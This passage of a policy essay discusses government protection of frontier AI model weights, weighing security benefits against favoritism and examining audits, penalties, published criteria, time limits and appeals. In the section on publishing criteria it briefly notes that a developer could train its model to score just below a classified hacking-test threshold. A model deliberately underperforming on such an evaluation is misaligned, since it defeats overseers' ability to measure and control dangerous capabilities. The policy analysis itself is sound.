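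RUSI argues that without a common standard, each company bargains with the government alone and is more exposed to pressure. It also notes that Trump has favored government stakes in AI companies, after the government took 10% of the chip maker Intel. If the government owned part of an AI company, an official deciding which companies to protect would also represent a shareholder in one of the candidates.

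Choosing national champions may also increase the number of foreign developers that hold model weights. RUSI expects the American restrictions to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty" in Europe and to make other countries rely more on open models. If an American program protected only favored American developers, allied governments would have another reason to support their own, whose weights might be easier to steal.

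The same shortage is the first argument for protecting only a few developers. Four developers that each face a government mock attack every quarter may be safer than seven that face one occasionally. In several of the race models, danger also rises with the number of developers, and protecting companies that already hold frontier weights adds no new holder. A small group is also easier to monitor, because officials can know the staff, sites and suppliers of three companies more thoroughly than those of ten. If governments refuse to choose, the richest companies will have the best security and spies will target the rest, so the field still won't be neutral.

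Both arguments can be right, because the safety argument is about how many developers the state protects, while the favoritism argument is about who picks them and on what grounds. A rule that protects every developer whose model beats the best open one would probably cover only a few companies today, without letting an official prefer one to another. It would still favor incumbents, and a badly set threshold would exclude an important developer, but an excluded company could see why it was excluded and what it would need to do to qualify. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to secret and unreviewable power.

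Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on an economics blog, proposes tests for government measures to prepare for automated AI research. Two of them apply to choosing which developers to protect: a measure should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious developers, and it should not create machinery that is easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A program that protects a single company fails the second test almost by definition. A rule based on government contracts fails the first if the more cautious company is the one that refuses certain military work.

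### Which conditions answer which objection

Security audits address the worry that public money will bring in badly guarded developers. RAND's legal model includes inspections, incident reports, quarterly risk reports and whistleblower protection, with penalties that rise, in the worst case, to a suspension of operations. These audits need the same scarce experts as the protection itself, although private auditors could do the routine part.

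The harder problem is how to penalize a developer that fails to meet the government's requirements. With most subsidies, the government can stop paying. But withdrawing protection from a careless company makes its weights easier to steal, which harms the public as well as the company. The government has to restrict the company's training runs or federal sales instead. Under Mitch and colleagues' authorization scheme, for example, an agency can revoke a company's right to sell to the government without weakening its defenses.

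Limits on how fast developers can advance are meant to answer the objection that protection intensifies the race, but they work badly as a condition of a subsidy because they bind only the companies that accept it. A company as rich as Anthropic could decline and pay for its own security, while a startup that accepted would fall further behind. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint also achieves much less than a rule for everybody. The condition would have more effect if it came with something that even the leaders want and can't buy, such as classified anti-tamper technology, or if a law imposed it on all developers. Companies have shown some interest in a general rule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs requirements for frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and promises proposals for pacing development.

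Publishing the criteria for protection is the most direct way to counter favoritism. The European Union's AI Act shows that a state can examine sensitive models under published rules. RUSI explains that the Act sets out when the EU's AI Office may demand information from developers and evaluate their models. The American threshold is classified, and there are decent reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. A foreign state could use the questions to learn which attacks worry the NSA, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the government could keep the questions secret and publish everything else, including what the test measures, who runs it, how often the threshold changes and which companies have passed. Spies would learn little new from a list of protected companies, except perhaps which companies are unprotected.

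A time limit on subsidized security keeps the chosen developers from becoming permanent favorites. It also avoids a standing promise to protect future developers, which could encourage entry. South Korea's reviews every six months put real pressure on the chosen groups, but they are too frequent for Level 5 security, because a company is unlikely to design its data center around a service that might end in half a year. A term of three to five years, after which developers would have to reapply, would fit the construction schedule better. When the term ends, the government would stop supporting new models but would have to keep protecting the weights the developer already holds until they are no longer worth stealing.

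An independent appeal can correct retaliatory or mistaken decisions, but the June order doesn't offer one. It includes the standard executive-order clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company has little to rely on if it disagrees with a designation. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, similarly calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight.

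An appeal over a subsidy could take longer than one over a ban without doing as much harm. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales in June, and a ruling in September would not have restored them. A developer wrongly refused a place in a protected building loses less from a few months' wait, provided its weights are not yet at the frontier. Whoever hears the case would need clearance to see the classified test results and enough technical knowledge to judge them. Few people have both, and most of them work for the agencies whose decisions they would review or for the companies that are appealing.
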